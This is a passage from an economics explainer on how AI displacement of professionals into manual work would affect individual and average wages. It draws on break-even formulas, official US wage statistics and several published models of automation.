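The calculation's biggest weakness is probably its assumption that both workers find and keep full-time work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 72.9 percent of long-tenured displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had jobs again in January 2026, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64. A 55-year-old developer may also find it harder to get an apprenticeship or to do heavy work for ten years. The calculation therefore probably understates the difference between the two ages.

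Measured losses also rise with age, though most of the people studied did not make such an extreme move. Davis and von Wachter estimate that men displaced in their thirties lose 7.7 percent of expected earnings, while men displaced at 51 to 60 lose 24.0 percent. Leenders and Wallenius (2025), in *Social Security and Life-Cycle Variation in the Cost of Job Loss*, found that German men's earnings losses five years after losing a job were 20 percent for those displaced at 30 and 41 percent for those displaced at 55.

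### What the old job would have paid

So far the baseline has been the developer's last salary. If developers' pay would have changed by a fraction $h$ since then, the condition becomes

$$(1+g)(1-p) \ge R(1+h)$$

Raises that a worker would have received in the old job make the loss larger. If developers' pay would have grown by 1 percent a year and electricians' pay grows by 3 percent, the younger worker's loss would be 36 percent instead of 24, and the older worker's would be 60 percent instead of 58. A 30-year-old might also have been promoted, which would add to the loss.

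But $h$ can be negative, because the automation that displaced one developer may also weaken the bargaining position of those who remain. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models one group of workers as perfectly replaceable by AI, so employers pay that group no more than the price of the AI that could do the same work. The group's wage falls as AI gets cheaper and its use spreads. Real developers do many things that AI can't fully replace, so any fall in their pay would probably be smaller than in the model.

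Suppose that automation cuts the average developer's pay by 30 percent, from $148,100 to about $103,700. A displaced developer who now earns the average for electricians, $71,490, makes 52 percent less than the old salary, but only 31 percent less than developers who kept their jobs. The ratio of developers' pay to electricians' pay has fallen from 2.07 to 1.45 because the remaining developers earn less. The displaced developer's income is the same in both comparisons. If developers' pay fell by more than 52 percent, the move would count as a gain in the second comparison.

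The lower wage is the right comparison for measuring what the layoff cost the developer, given that automation happened anyway. Without the layoff, the developer would have earned $103,700, and a policy that only protected the job would have preserved only that much. To measure what automation as a whole cost the developer, the right comparison is the old wage. It is also closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether displaced workers can make up their losses, since workers based their plans, and often their mortgages, on the old salary.

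Empirical researchers have to make the same choice. Davis and von Wachter use the earnings of similar workers who kept their jobs in the same years to estimate what displaced workers would have earned. They also discuss subtracting the fall in earnings among people who stayed at firms with mass layoffs. This gives somewhat smaller losses, but they consider it unclear whether that fall should be subtracted or counted as part of the damage. If AI lowers pay across a whole profession, similar workers at other firms will earn less too. These studies could then report modest losses from displacement even though everyone in the profession had become much poorer.

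### Cheaper goods as a partial offset

Automation can also help displaced workers by lowering prices. If a share $s$ of a household's spending goes on things whose price falls by a fraction $d$, the same purchases cost $1 - sd$ times as much as before. The household's pay can then buy more by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - sd}$$

If 30 percent of spending goes on things that fall to half their price, the old shopping basket costs 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85 percent of what it did, and the same pay buys 1 / 0.85 = 1.18 times as much. A worker who goes from the professional average of $50.41 an hour to the manual average of $23.40 takes a 54 percent pay cut. At the lower prices, $23.40 buys what $27.53 used to buy, so the real cut is about 45 percent.

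The fixed basket slightly understates the gain because people usually buy more of what has become cheaper. If the household kept spending 30 percent of its budget on the cheaper goods, and so bought twice as much of them, the gain under the usual formula for that case would be 23 percent instead of 18, and the real pay cut would be 43 percent.

Lower prices also reduce the rise in pay that a mover needs. With a gap of 2.15 and a 20 percent shortfall, manual pay would have to rise by 128 percent instead of 169 percent. But lower prices alone can't plausibly close a gap that wide. Even if all prices halved and newcomers faced no shortfall, the average professional who moved to an average manual job would still be about 7 percent worse off than before.

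This adjustment applies only to pay growth that has not been corrected for prices. American wages have grown 0.9 percent a year in real terms, which already includes any benefit from cheaper goods, so adding another 18 percent would count that benefit twice. Lower prices bring the displaced developer closer to the old standard of living, but they don't narrow the gap with former colleagues who still have the old job, because those colleagues pay the same prices.

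The benefit also depends on what the household buys. If AI mainly lowers the price of software, entertainment and professional advice, a family that spends most of its money on rent and food will gain little. Payments on a fixed-rate mortgage don't fall at all. Mortgage payments of $30,000 a year take 20 percent of the average developer's pre-tax salary and 42 percent of the average electrician's.

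## How moves between occupations change the average wage

Manual pay would have to rise by 115 percent for the average professional to earn as much as before in an average manual job. The average wage across all workers can hold steady with a much smaller rise, because about 68 million people already do manual work and a modest raise for each of them can outweigh the large losses of those who move.

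### The break-even gap for the average

Let $d$ be the share of all workers who lose a job and move into manual work, and let $m$ be the share who already work there. As in the mover's formula, $W$ is average manual pay before the change, $g$ is the rise in manual pay and $p$ is the newcomer shortfall. Assume that every displaced worker finds a manual job and that nobody else's pay changes. The number of workers then doesn't change, so the average wage stays the same if total pay does.

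Existing manual workers gain $gW$ each. Movers used to earn $R \times W$ and now earn $W(1+g)(1-p)$. The average holds if the gains at least match the losses:

$$m \times gW \;\ge\; d \times \big[R \times W - W(1+g)(1-p)\big]$$

Dividing both sides by $dW$ and rearranging gives the largest wage gap at which the average holds:

$$R \;\le\; (1+g)(1-p) + g\,\frac{m}{d}$$

The first term, $(1+g)(1-p)$, is the mover's own break-even gap. In the second term, $m/d$ is the number of existing manual workers per mover, and $g$ is the raise each of them gets, as a fraction of old manual pay. Their product is the existing workers' total raise per mover. This term shrinks as more people move, so the condition for the average approaches the condition for the mover.

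Manual occupations have 44 percent of jobs, so $m$ is 0.44. If 5 percent of all workers move, there are 8.8 existing manual workers for each mover. With no newcomer shortfall and a 12 percent rise in manual pay, the break-even gap for the average wage is 1.12 + 0.12 × 8.8, or about 2.18. This is just above the gap of 2.15 between professional and manual pay. The movers themselves break even only if the gap is no more than 1.12.

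If 10 percent of all workers move, there are only 4.4 existing manual workers for each mover. With the same 12 percent rise in manual wages, the average wage then falls if movers used to earn more than 1.65 times what manual workers earned before the rise. Typical professionals earned more than that.

### How much manual pay would have to rise

Solving the condition for $g$ gives the rise in manual pay that keeps the average from falling:

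$$g \;\ge\; \frac{R-(1-p)}{(1-p)+m/d}$$

The table applies this to professionals who move to average manual jobs, with R = 2.15. The last column shows how far each mover's pay remains below their old wage if manual pay rises by exactly the amount needed and newcomers face no shortfall.

| Share of all workers who move | Number of people | Rise needed, no shortfall | Rise needed, p = 20% | Mover's remaining loss, no shortfall |
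|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 million | 3% | 3% | 52% |
| 5% | 7.8 million | 12% | 14% | 48% |
| 10% | 15.5 million | 21% | 26% | 44% |
| 20% | 31.1 million | 36% | 45% | 37% |
| 36% | 56.0 million | 52% | 67% | 29% |

The last row is an extreme case in which every professional and manager moves. Even then, the wage rise needed to keep the average wage unchanged is less than half the 115 percent the movers need to make up their losses.

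The result depends heavily on which workers move. Sales and office workers earn only 9 percent more than manual workers, so if they were the 5 percent who moved, a rise of about 0.9 percent in manual pay would keep the average wage unchanged.

Spread over ten years, the 12 percent rise in manual pay needed in the 5 percent case is about 1.1 percent a year, slightly faster than the 0.9 percent at which American real wages have recently grown. The 36 percent case would need 4.3 percent a year. Both rises would only keep the average wage flat. That is a low standard over a decade, because at 0.9 percent a year the average would otherwise have grown by about 9 percent.

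The assumption that nobody else's pay changes is probably the least realistic. Suppose 5 percent of workers move and the professionals who keep their jobs take a 10 percent pay cut because AI has weakened their bargaining position. Manual pay would then have to rise by about 25 percent, instead of 12 percent, to keep the average wage steady. If AI instead made the remaining professionals more valuable, an 8.6 percent raise for them would keep the average steady without any rise in manual pay, so neither the movers nor the existing manual workers would benefit.

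The formula also treats $g$ and $d$ as independent, although the movers themselves affect manual pay. When 5 percent of all workers move, the manual workforce grows by 11 percent, and manual pay has to rise by 12 percent despite the extra competition for jobs. When 36 percent move, the manual workforce grows by 82 percent.

### Gains that could compensate the movers

In the 5 percent case, average manual pay has to rise from $23.40 to $26.16 an hour to keep the overall average wage unchanged. Each mover's pay falls from $50.41 to $26.16 an hour, a loss of $24.25, or 48 percent. There are 8.8 existing manual workers for each mover, and they each gain $2.76 an hour, which together offsets the mover's loss.

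A government could in principle collect those gains and give them to the movers. But full compensation would take the entire raise from every existing manual worker. Manual workers would be back at $23.40 an hour and the movers at $50.41, so nobody would be better off than before. If the government took half of each raise, the movers would receive about $12 an hour on top of their new wages and still be 24 percent below their old pay.

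A rise in the average wage is a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, as far as wages are concerned, because the workers who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. This holds even if they never pay that compensation. The rise is also a Pareto improvement only if no worker ends up worse off, either because the losers are actually compensated or because nobody lost wages in the first place.

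The payments are unlikely to happen by themselves. American unemployment benefit generally stops when a person returns to full-time work, so it doesn't make up the difference between a developer's salary and a labourer's. A transfer from manual workers would be hard to defend, since it would tax people earning $26 an hour to restore the incomes of people who used to earn $50.

Employers and the buyers of their products are more plausible sources of compensation. Suppose an employer replaces a professional who cost $50.41 an hour with an AI system that costs $10. The employer saves $40.41 an hour, which is more than the $24.25 the professional loses by changing occupation. That saving may go to shareholders as profit or to customers as lower prices, neither of which counts as wages. The average wage could therefore fall even though the economy had gained enough to compensate everyone who moved.

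### When pay rises in every group and the average falls

A composition effect is a change in average pay that comes from people moving between occupations. It can be large enough to hide pay changes within those occupations. In the next example, professional pay rises by 2 percent and manual pay by 5 percent, while 5 percent of the workforce moves from professional to manual work and earns the same as the manual workers already there.

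| Group | Share of jobs before | Share of jobs after | Hourly pay before | Hourly pay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 36% | 31% | $50.41 | $51.42 |
| Sales and office | 20% | 20% | $25.50 | $25.50 |
| Manual | 44% | 49% | $23.40 | $24.57 |
| All workers | 100% | 100% | $33.54 | $33.08 |

Pay doesn't fall in any group, yet the average drops by 1.4 percent. To separate the two causes, let $s_i$ be a group's share of jobs and $w_i$ its average pay, with 0 for before and 1 for after:

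$$\bar{w}_1 - \bar{w}_0 = \underbrace{\sum_i s_{i0}\,(w_{i1}-w_{i0})}_{\text{pay changes within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_i (s_{i1}-s_{i0})\,w_{i1}}_{\text{composition effect}}$$

Pay increases within groups raise the average wage by 88 cents, or 2.6 percent. The composition effect, 5 percent of the difference between $24.57 and $51.42, lowers it by $1.34, or 4.0 percent.

Clinton (2018), in *An average mystery in hours and earnings data entails a weighty explanation*, gives a simpler case with two industries. Hourly pay rises from $25 to $26 in one and from $10 to $11 in the other, but the average falls from $17.50 to $16.00 because hours double in the lower-paid industry. The average can also rise while earnings fall in each group. Clinton shows that average weekly earnings fell in both goods-producing and service industries between July and August 2017, while the private-sector average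 rose by $1.72.

As in the earlier ten-person example, the average wage falls less if displaced workers find no job than if they move to lower-paid jobs. Suppose pay stays the same in every group and 5 percent of the workforce loses professional jobs. The average wage falls by 4.0 percent if all of them take manual jobs. If none of them finds work, it falls by only 2.6 percent, even though total pay falls by 7.5 percent.

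### How official statistics treat people who move

Three widely used American measures treat composition differently. If each covered everyone in the example above, one would show pay falling and the other two would show it rising.

**Average hourly earnings** come from a monthly survey of private employers outside farming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides total pay by total paid hours, so each industry counts according to its current size. The Bureau's *Real Earnings Technical Note* warns that shifts between high-wage and low-wage industries affect the average, and that the Bureau does not adjust for occupation. Average hourly earnings would fall by 1.4 percent in the example.

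The Employment Cost Index holds the mix of jobs fixed. A Bureau employee picks a few people at random from an employer's staff list and groups each one with colleagues who have the same job, such as three full-time cashiers. The Bureau compares the average pay for that job every three months. The job keeps its original weight even if the employer hires or dismisses people.

This index weights each group by its share of total pay. If it covered all workers, professionals would account for 54 percent of it, although they have only 36 percent of jobs. In the example, the index would rise by 2.6 percent, the same as the part of the change that comes from pay within groups.

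The fixed mix eventually goes out of date. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Introducing 2021 fixed employment weights and 2018 SOC codes*, the index used the 2012 job mix until September 2022 and has used the 2021 mix since then. Between 2012 and 2021, office and administrative support fell from 16.6 to 12.9 percent of the private-industry jobs the index covers.

Even when the mix of jobs is held fixed, average pay can change because the workers within each job change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that from 2006 to 2019, average pay grew by 4.6 percent a year in jobs that were losing workers, 2.2 percent in jobs where the number of workers stayed the same, and 1.1 percent in jobs that were adding workers. New workers tend to earn less than the people already there, and the people who leave tend to earn less than those who stay, so hiring tends to lower a job's average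 pay and departures tend to raise it.

These effects mostly cancel out in the overall index, but they could mislead anyone who compares occupations during a wave of AI displacement. If software companies dismissed mainly junior developers, the average pay of the remaining developers would rise without anyone getting a raise. If many of the juniors became construction labourers, they would lower labourers' average pay, even if no existing labourer took a cut. A reader of the index could then conclude that developers were doing well and labourers badly. And if a company abolished a developer's job, there would be no later wage to compare with the old one, so the index would not record the developer's loss as a pay cut.

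The *Wage Growth Tracker* follows the same people's pay over a year. The Atlanta Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, produces it from the government's household survey. Interviewers contact each address monthly for four months, stop for eight, and resume for another four. They ask about earnings in the fourth and last interviews, which are a year apart. The tracker matches about 2,000 people a month in this way and reports the median change in their hourly pay.

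The tracker's headline figure is a median, so it doesn't show how much pay people lose when they move to lower-paid occupations. A developer who became an electrician would count as one person with a large pay cut. In the example, 5 percent of people lose about half their pay, 20 percent see no change, 31 percent gain 2 percent and 44 percent gain 5 percent. The median is a 2 percent gain, and it would be the same whether the movers had lost a tenth of their pay or nearly all of it.

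Many displaced professionals would also be missing from the data. The tracker includes only people who have a wage at both interviews, so it leaves out anyone who is still searching a year later. It also leaves out people who move house, because the survey follows addresses rather than people.

It also excludes people whose pay is so high that the Census Bureau hides the exact figure to protect their privacy. The Atlanta Fed gives this limit as $150,000 a year from 2003 onward, although the Census Bureau changed its rules in 2024. A limit of $150,000 would exclude a large minority of software developers.

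The people who remain in the sample are older and more educated than workers in general. The Atlanta Fed (2024) publishes another version that gives more weight to younger and less educated workers. This makes the sample more representative of employed people, but it can't account for the losses of those without jobs.

Weinstock (2023), in *A Comparison of Selected Official Wage Measures*, concludes that the best official wage measure depends on the question. Average hourly earnings are the closest of the three to the average wage in the break-even formula. The Employment Cost Index is better for estimating $g$, the growth of pay within manual occupations. None of the headline figures shows how pay changed for the workers who switched occupations.

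### The jump in average pay in spring 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic produced an unusually large composition effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2020) reports that average hourly earnings in the private sector rose 4.7 percent, from $28.67 in March 2020 to $30.01 in April. Employers cut 20.5 million jobs that month, including 47 percent of the jobs in leisure and hospitality.

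The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed the jump in average hourly pay largely to job losses among lower-paid workers. Although average hourly pay rose by 4.7 percent, paid hours fell by 15.0 percent, so total weekly pay fell by 11.0 percent (1.047 × 0.850 = 0.890).

Data on individuals support the Bureau's explanation. Economists at the Dallas Fed found that people who were not working in 2020 had earned an average of $18.18 an hour in 2019, compared with $23.46 for those who were still working.

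*The Illusion of Wage Growth* (Crust, Daly and Hobijn, 2020) found the same pattern in the weekly pay of full-time workers. Median pay in the second quarter of 2020 was 10.4 percent higher than a year earlier, a rise almost 8 percentage points larger than among people who had worked full time throughout the year. About half of those who left full-time work for unemployment or stopped looking for a job were from the lowest-paid quarter of workers.

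The next table compares the three measures' figures for the invented example with their published figures for spring 2020.

| Measure | What it holds fixed | Example: 5% move from professional to manual work | Published growth over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hourly earnings | Nothing | −1.4% | 7.9%, to April 2020 |
| Employment Cost Index, private wages | The mix of jobs | 2.6% | 2.9%, to June 2020 |
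| Wage Growth Tracker | The people | 2.0% | 3.3%, to April 2020 |

Wage growth slowed that spring on both measures that control for composition. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2020), private wage growth fell from 3.3 percent in the year to March to 2.9 percent in the year to June. On the tracker, wage growth fell from 3.7 percent in February to 3.3 percent in April.

Even the tracker's slowdown was largely a composition effect, according to the Atlanta Fed's *A Couple of Insights from the April Current Population Survey* (2020). Workers aged 16 to 24 usually get the fastest raises. Their median raise over the previous year was about 7.8 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for all workers. Between February and April, their share of employment fell from about 12 percent to under 10 percent. This raised average pay, because young workers earn little, but lowered median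 wage growth.

Job losses among professionals would lower average pay, rather than raise it as job losses did in 2020, because the people losing their jobs would be paid more than average. The effect might also last longer. Of the 23.1 million people unemployed in April 2020, 18.1 million said they were on temporary layoff. Crust and colleagues expected the composition effect to reverse as low-paid workers returned, holding down average wage growth during the recovery. A developer whose job had been permanently replaced by AI could not return to it, so average pay would recover only if pay rose within occupations or people moved back into better-paid work.

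## Models of what happens to manual wages when displaced workers arrive

If 5 percent of all workers moved from professional to manual jobs, manual pay would have to rise by about 12 percent to keep the average wage steady, even as millions of newcomers competed for the same jobs. Economists' models produce different results on whether that could happen, mainly because their assumptions differ about demand for manual work and about who can move into it.

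### Supply and demand

Manual occupations account for 44 percent of jobs, so if 5 percent of all workers move into them, the manual workforce grows by about 11 percent (0.05 / 0.44). Employers will hire the extra people only if pay falls or they need more manual work done.

The elasticity of labour demand, $\varepsilon$, is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1 percent. Let $B$ be the factor by which demand for manual work grows at unchanged pay. As before, $d$ is the share of all workers who move, $m$ is the share already in manual work and $g$ is the change in manual pay. Then

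$$1+g = \left(\frac{B}{1+d/m}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}$$

With an elasticity of 1 and no new demand ($B = 1$), manual pay falls by about 10 percent, from $23.40 to $21.01 an hour. An average professional who moves to manual work then earns 58 percent less than before, compared with 54 percent less if manual pay had not fallen. Each existing manual worker loses $2.39 an hour.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in manual pay with no new demand | Growth in demand needed for pay to rise 12% |
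|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −19% | 18% |
| 1 | −10% | 25% |
| 2 | −5% | 40% |

Whatever the elasticity, employers' total spending on manual pay would have to grow by about 25 percent, because 11 percent more people would each earn 12 percent more (1.114 × 1.12 = 1.25). Total pay for one hour of work by everyone in manual jobs would have to rise from $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion. The extra $0.4 billion is about what the movers together earned in an hour as professionals, so spending on manual work would have to grow by roughly as much as automation had cut from professional pay.

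If all professionals moved, the manual workforce would grow by 82 percent. With an elasticity of 1 and no new demand, manual wages would fall by 45 percent. To hold the average steady, manual wages would have to rise by 52 percent, which would nearly triple total manual pay because the workforce would also be larger.

### Kording and Marinescu's two sectors

The formula takes the growth in demand as given. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, try to explain where that growth would come from. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, where people can do the work remotely, and a physical sector, where someone has to be present. The physical sector includes surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as well as manual occupations, so a programmer who became a classroom teacher would move into it.

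Each sector combines workers with its own kind of capital. The two sectors' outputs, $P$ and $I$, then combine into total output $Y$:

$$P = \left[\alpha_P K_P^{\rho_P} + (1-\alpha_P)(\beta L)^{\rho_P}\right]^{1/\rho_P}$$

$$I = \left[\alpha_I^{1-\rho_I} K_I^{\rho_I} + (1-\alpha_I)^{1-\rho_I}\big((1-\beta)L\big)^{\rho_I}\right]^{\theta_I/\rho_I}$$

$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

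- **Labour.** $L$ is the total workforce and $\beta$ is the share of it in the physical sector.
- **Capital.** $K_P$ is physical capital, such as machines and buildings. $K_I$ is AI capital, roughly the available computing power adjusted for how efficiently AI uses it.
- **Automation.** $\alpha_I$ is the share of intelligence tasks that AI has taken over.
- **Weights.** $\alpha_P$ is the weight of capital in the physical sector, and $\tau$ is the weight of the physical sector in total output.
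- **Returns to scale.** $\theta_I$ is 0.94, so doubling both AI and labour in the intelligence sector slightly less than doubles its output.
- **Substitution.** Each $\rho$ corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of $1/(1-\rho)$.

In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, the elasticity of substitution between physical and intelligence output is 0.6, which makes them complements. A restaurant needs both a cook and a recipe, and a better recipe can't replace the cook. If physical output stays fixed, each addition of AI raises total output by less than the one before, which they call intelligence saturation. Within the intelligence sector, tasks substitute for one another fairly easily, with an elasticity of 2.2.

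Workers can change sectors instantly and at no cost. They go wherever pay is higher, so both sectors end up paying the same wage.

### The scale effect and the reallocation effect

When AI takes over more intelligence tasks, intelligence output grows, which makes physical work more valuable and raises wages. This is the scale effect. But workers also move from the intelligence sector to the physical one, where more of them share a fixed amount of capital, and this lowers wages. In Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, Marinescu compares this reallocation effect to having more and more drivers for the same number of cars.

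The baseline uses the same elasticity between the two sectors as between labour and capital in the physical sector ($\rho = \rho_P$). The wage $w$ then changes according to

$$\frac{d\ln w}{d\alpha_I} = (1-\rho)\left(\underbrace{\frac{\partial \ln Y}{\partial \alpha_I}}_{\text{scale}} - \underbrace{\frac{d\ln \beta}{d\alpha_I}}_{\text{reallocation}}\right)$$

The wage therefore rises only while output grows by a larger percentage than the physical workforce. Kording and Marinescu plot their simulation results without listing the numbers. Solving their equations with the baseline values, and with the amounts of AI and physical capital fixed throughout, gives the following path.

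| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in the physical sector | Output (index) | Wage (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 32 | 76 |
| 14% | 48% | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 60% | 127 | 101.7 |
| 37% | 64% | 136 | 101.5 |
| 60% | 77% | 158 | 98 |
| 90% | 93% | 180 | 89 |
| 100% | 100% | 186 | 82 |

Both indexes equal 100 at 14 percent automation, Kording and Marinescu's rough estimate for 2018. They base that estimate on the fall in routine work from 49 to 35 percent of cognitive jobs since the late 1970s and 1980s. As automation rises from 14 to 30 percent, output grows by 27 percent and the physical workforce by 26 percent, so the wage rises slightly. As automation rises from 30 to 60 percent, output grows by 25 percent and the physical workforce by 27 percent, so the wage falls.

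Briefly's *AI pay gains could peak soon*, a summary of press coverage, puts the wage peak at 37 percent of tasks automated. Penn's School of Social Policy & Practice, in *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*, puts it at about a third. Kording and Marinescu's paper gives no figure. Their equations put the peak close to 30 percent, but the curve is so flat there that the wage at 37 percent is only about 0.2 percent lower, so the exact location matters little. It matters more for displaced workers that the wage at 14 percent automation is already within 2 percent of its peak, so further automation could never produce a 12 percent rise in this simulation.

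Kording and Marinescu chose the weights $\alpha_P$ and $\tau$ to illustrate a wage that rises and then falls, so the shape of the curve is not a forecast. When they raise $\tau$ from 0.20 to 0.35, giving physical output more weight, wages rise all the way to full automation. The baseline also fits today's economy loosely. It puts 48 percent of workers in the physical sector at 14 percent automation, while they estimate the actual share at about 30 percent.

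Wages at full automation depend heavily on how easily intelligence output can replace physical output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, wages are higher than with no automation. With 0.9, they are much lower, because customers can more easily replace in-person services with virtual ones. Doubling physical capital raises the peak wage, since each newcomer to the physical sector has more equipment to work with.

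### What changes if AI keeps growing

Kording and Marinescu also simulate an economy in which AI automates every intelligence task over five years while AI capital keeps growing. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every 24 months, wages rise more slowly but still don't fall. Wages fall during the transition only when AI capital grows at the slower rate and the elasticity between the sectors is 1.33, which makes them substitutes. Wages then recover slowly and can keep growing for as long as AI capital does.

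Automation gives a worker's task to AI, while AI growth adds computing power to tasks that AI already does. The added computing power raises the value of physical work without displacing anyone from a task.

With the baseline values, even unlimited AI could not raise the wage above about 5.6 times its level at 14 percent automation, because physical capital stays fixed. The model can therefore produce an 18 percent fall in pay at full automation or a more than fivefold rise, depending on how much AI capital accumulates. In five years, AI capital would grow about a thousandfold if it doubled every six months, but less than sixfold if it doubled every 24 months.

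All these results assume that people keep the physical work. Kording and Marinescu argue that robots are getting cheaper much more slowly than AI. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, but the decline is slowing. A reader of Kording's blog post objected that robots may be held back mainly by their lack of intelligence, in which case better AI would speed up robotics. If machines could profitably replace all labour, wages in the model would fall to zero.

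### Why one wage cannot show one person's loss

All workers in the model are identical and earn the same wage, so R is always 1 and the model can't show what happens to someone who leaves a well-paid occupation for a lower-paid one. If the wage doubled, every worker in the model would be twice as well off. But developers earn 2.85 times as much as construction labourers, so a developer who became a labourer would still earn about 30 percent less than before, even if labourers' pay doubled.

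The model's wage is most useful as a guide to $g$, the growth of pay in destination occupations, but it leaves out the cost of changing jobs. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that this cost is substantial, and that laid-off workers could take significant pay cuts in the short to medium term even if automation eventually raised the average wage.

In the model, a falling share of employment in the intelligence sector is a warning sign for wages. Automation always raises output in the model, so it can lower wages only if the physical sector's share of employment rises and the intelligence sector's share falls. Even then, wages may not fall, because output may grow fast enough to outweigh the crowding. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, an article for a general audience, Körding and Marinescu reverse the condition and write that wages can't fall "unless the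 share of workers in intelligence jobs rises." The paper and Körding's blog post state the condition correctly.

### A tax model with fixed worker types

In other models, at the opposite extreme from free movement, nobody can change occupation. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, study such an economy, with cognitive workers, manual workers, traditional capital and AI. They assume that more AI lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay, while more traditional capital raises it.

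In Growiec and colleagues' model, the government chooses how much cognitive and manual workers each work and consume, but it must ensure that neither group would prefer the other's combination. They conclude that the government should start taxing AI once manual jobs begin to look attractive to cognitive workers.

Their proofs use a different condition. The tax on AI becomes optimal when manual workers are on the verge of preferring cognitive workers' combination of earnings and consumption, which is most plausible once manual work pays more. Suppose cognitive workers earn $160 for eight hours at $20 an hour. A manual worker who earns $40 an hour could make the same amount in four hours, and might prefer to work less and consume what a cognitive worker consumes. If more AI reduced cognitive pay to $15 an hour, cognitive workers would earn $120 for eight hours, which the manual worker could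 make in three. Taxing AI limits this temptation by supporting cognitive pay. If cognitive workers are instead the ones tempted, the government should subsidise AI and tax traditional capital.

In either case, a worker's type is permanent, so no displaced professionals move into manual work and push down its pay. The model also describes only relative pay. The gap between cognitive and manual pay could close because cognitive pay fell while manual pay stayed the same, which would leave a displaced developer no closer to their old salary.

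### Workers tied to the price of AI

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (July 2026) also assumes that workers cannot move between groups, but it tracks each group's pay. Substitutable workers, such as routine coders and translators, do work that AI can do equally well. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, help build AI. The remaining workers, including nurses and some service workers, do jobs that AI cannot take over and are not needed to build it.

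Substitutable workers' pay follows the price of AI down. Building AI requires complementary workers, so competition for them pushes up their pay. While AI is spreading, the ratio of complementary pay $w_C$ to substitutable pay $w_S$ is

$$\frac{w_C}{w_S} = (A\,\Phi)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $A$ is the productivity of AI production, $\alpha$ is complementary workers' share of the cost of building AI, and $\Phi$ is a constant that depends on $\alpha$. The sizes of the two groups don't appear in the formula. Retraining some substitutable workers as engineers would raise those people's pay, but it would not narrow the gap for the rest.

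In one of the paper's numerical examples, the three groups are the same size and start with equal pay, and AI production uses substitutable and complementary labour in equal shares. AI starts to spread when $A$ reaches 2. At about 3.46, it has replaced all the substitutable workers outside AI production, and complementary workers earn three times as much as they do. Solving the model at that point gives the following changes from the start:

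| | Change |
|---|---|
| Total output | +10% |
| Pay of substitutable workers | −45% |
| Pay of workers in jobs AI neither replaces nor needs for its own production | +10% |
| Pay of complementary workers | +65% |

Substitutable workers can recover only if they can help build AI. In this example they can, by testing it for instance, so their pay stops falling after this point and then grows with output. If producing AI doesn't require their labor, their pay keeps falling. If AI can also replace them in AI production, the transition never finishes.

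The 10 percent gain for workers such as nurses depends on nobody else being able to join their group. Substitutable workers who could move into it would double their pay, since by then the nurses' group earns twice as much as they do. Their arrival would also hold down pay in the nurses' group. If workers could move freely, as in Kording and Marinescu's model, both groups would earn the same.

Because total output rises, taxes could in principle compensate the substitutable workers, who otherwise bear the whole loss. At the point shown in the table, a tax of about 27 percent on complementary workers' pay would raise enough to restore substitutable workers' old wages.

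### The Citrini scenario and Citadel Securities' reply

CitriniResearch's February 2026 scenario combines crowding in lower-paid work with a fall in spending. Professionals who lose their jobs, such as a product manager who becomes an Uber driver, move into service and gig work in large numbers, and pay falls there too. Households cut their spending, and companies that lose sales respond by replacing more workers with AI.

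In the supply-and-demand formula, displaced workers increase the supply of manual labour while their lost spending reduces demand for it. Assuming an elasticity of 1, if 5 percent of all workers moved into manual work and demand for it also fell by 5 percent, manual pay would drop by about 15 percent, compared with 10 percent if demand had not changed.

Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argued in a reply the same month that companies usually adopt new technology slowly, even when the technology improves fast. It also argued that replacing large numbers of office workers would require far more computing power, which would push up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. It pointed out that higher productivity lowers costs and raises real incomes, so total demand need not collapse.

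The argument about adoption is a good reason to doubt the scenario's speed, which matters because the crowding would do less damage if it were spread over decades. The argument about incomes is less reassuring for manual workers. Someone receives the money that a company saves on a developer's salary, but that money raises manual pay only if the recipients spend enough of it on things like building work, care or restaurant meals, and they could spend it on more computing power instead.

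### Why companies might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* explains why companies might keep automating even if it destroys the spending they depend on. In this model, competing firms decide how many tasks to automate, knowing that displaced workers will spend less on what the firms sell.

Suppose seven firms pay workers $100 per task, and AI can do the same task for $30. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay, so η is 0.3, and they normally spend half their income on these firms' products. Automating one task saves a firm $70. The displaced worker's income falls by $70, which costs the seven firms $35 in sales. The firm that automated loses only a seventh of those sales, or $5, and its rivals lose the other $30.

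Automation therefore looks worth $65 to an individual firm but is worth only $35 to all seven together. Each additional task is harder to automate. With the integration cost in the paper's seven-firm example, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although every firm would earn more if they all stopped at 35 percent. Workers would also be better off, because fewer would lose their jobs.

Whether firms automate too much or too little depends on how much of their pay displaced workers recover. If workers recovered 80 percent (η = 0.8), each firm would automate 69 percent of its tasks, compared with a joint optimum of 60 percent. If they recovered all of it (η = 1), both figures would be 70 percent. If they earned more than before, their spending would rise, and firms would automate too little.

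A tax of $30 per automated task would bring the firms to the joint optimum in the first example, because it charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose when it automates. A universal basic income would raise everyone's spending but would not change the firms' incentive to automate, because people would receive it whether or not they had been displaced. Insurance that paid displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages would raise η, which would bring the firms' choice closer to the joint optimum.

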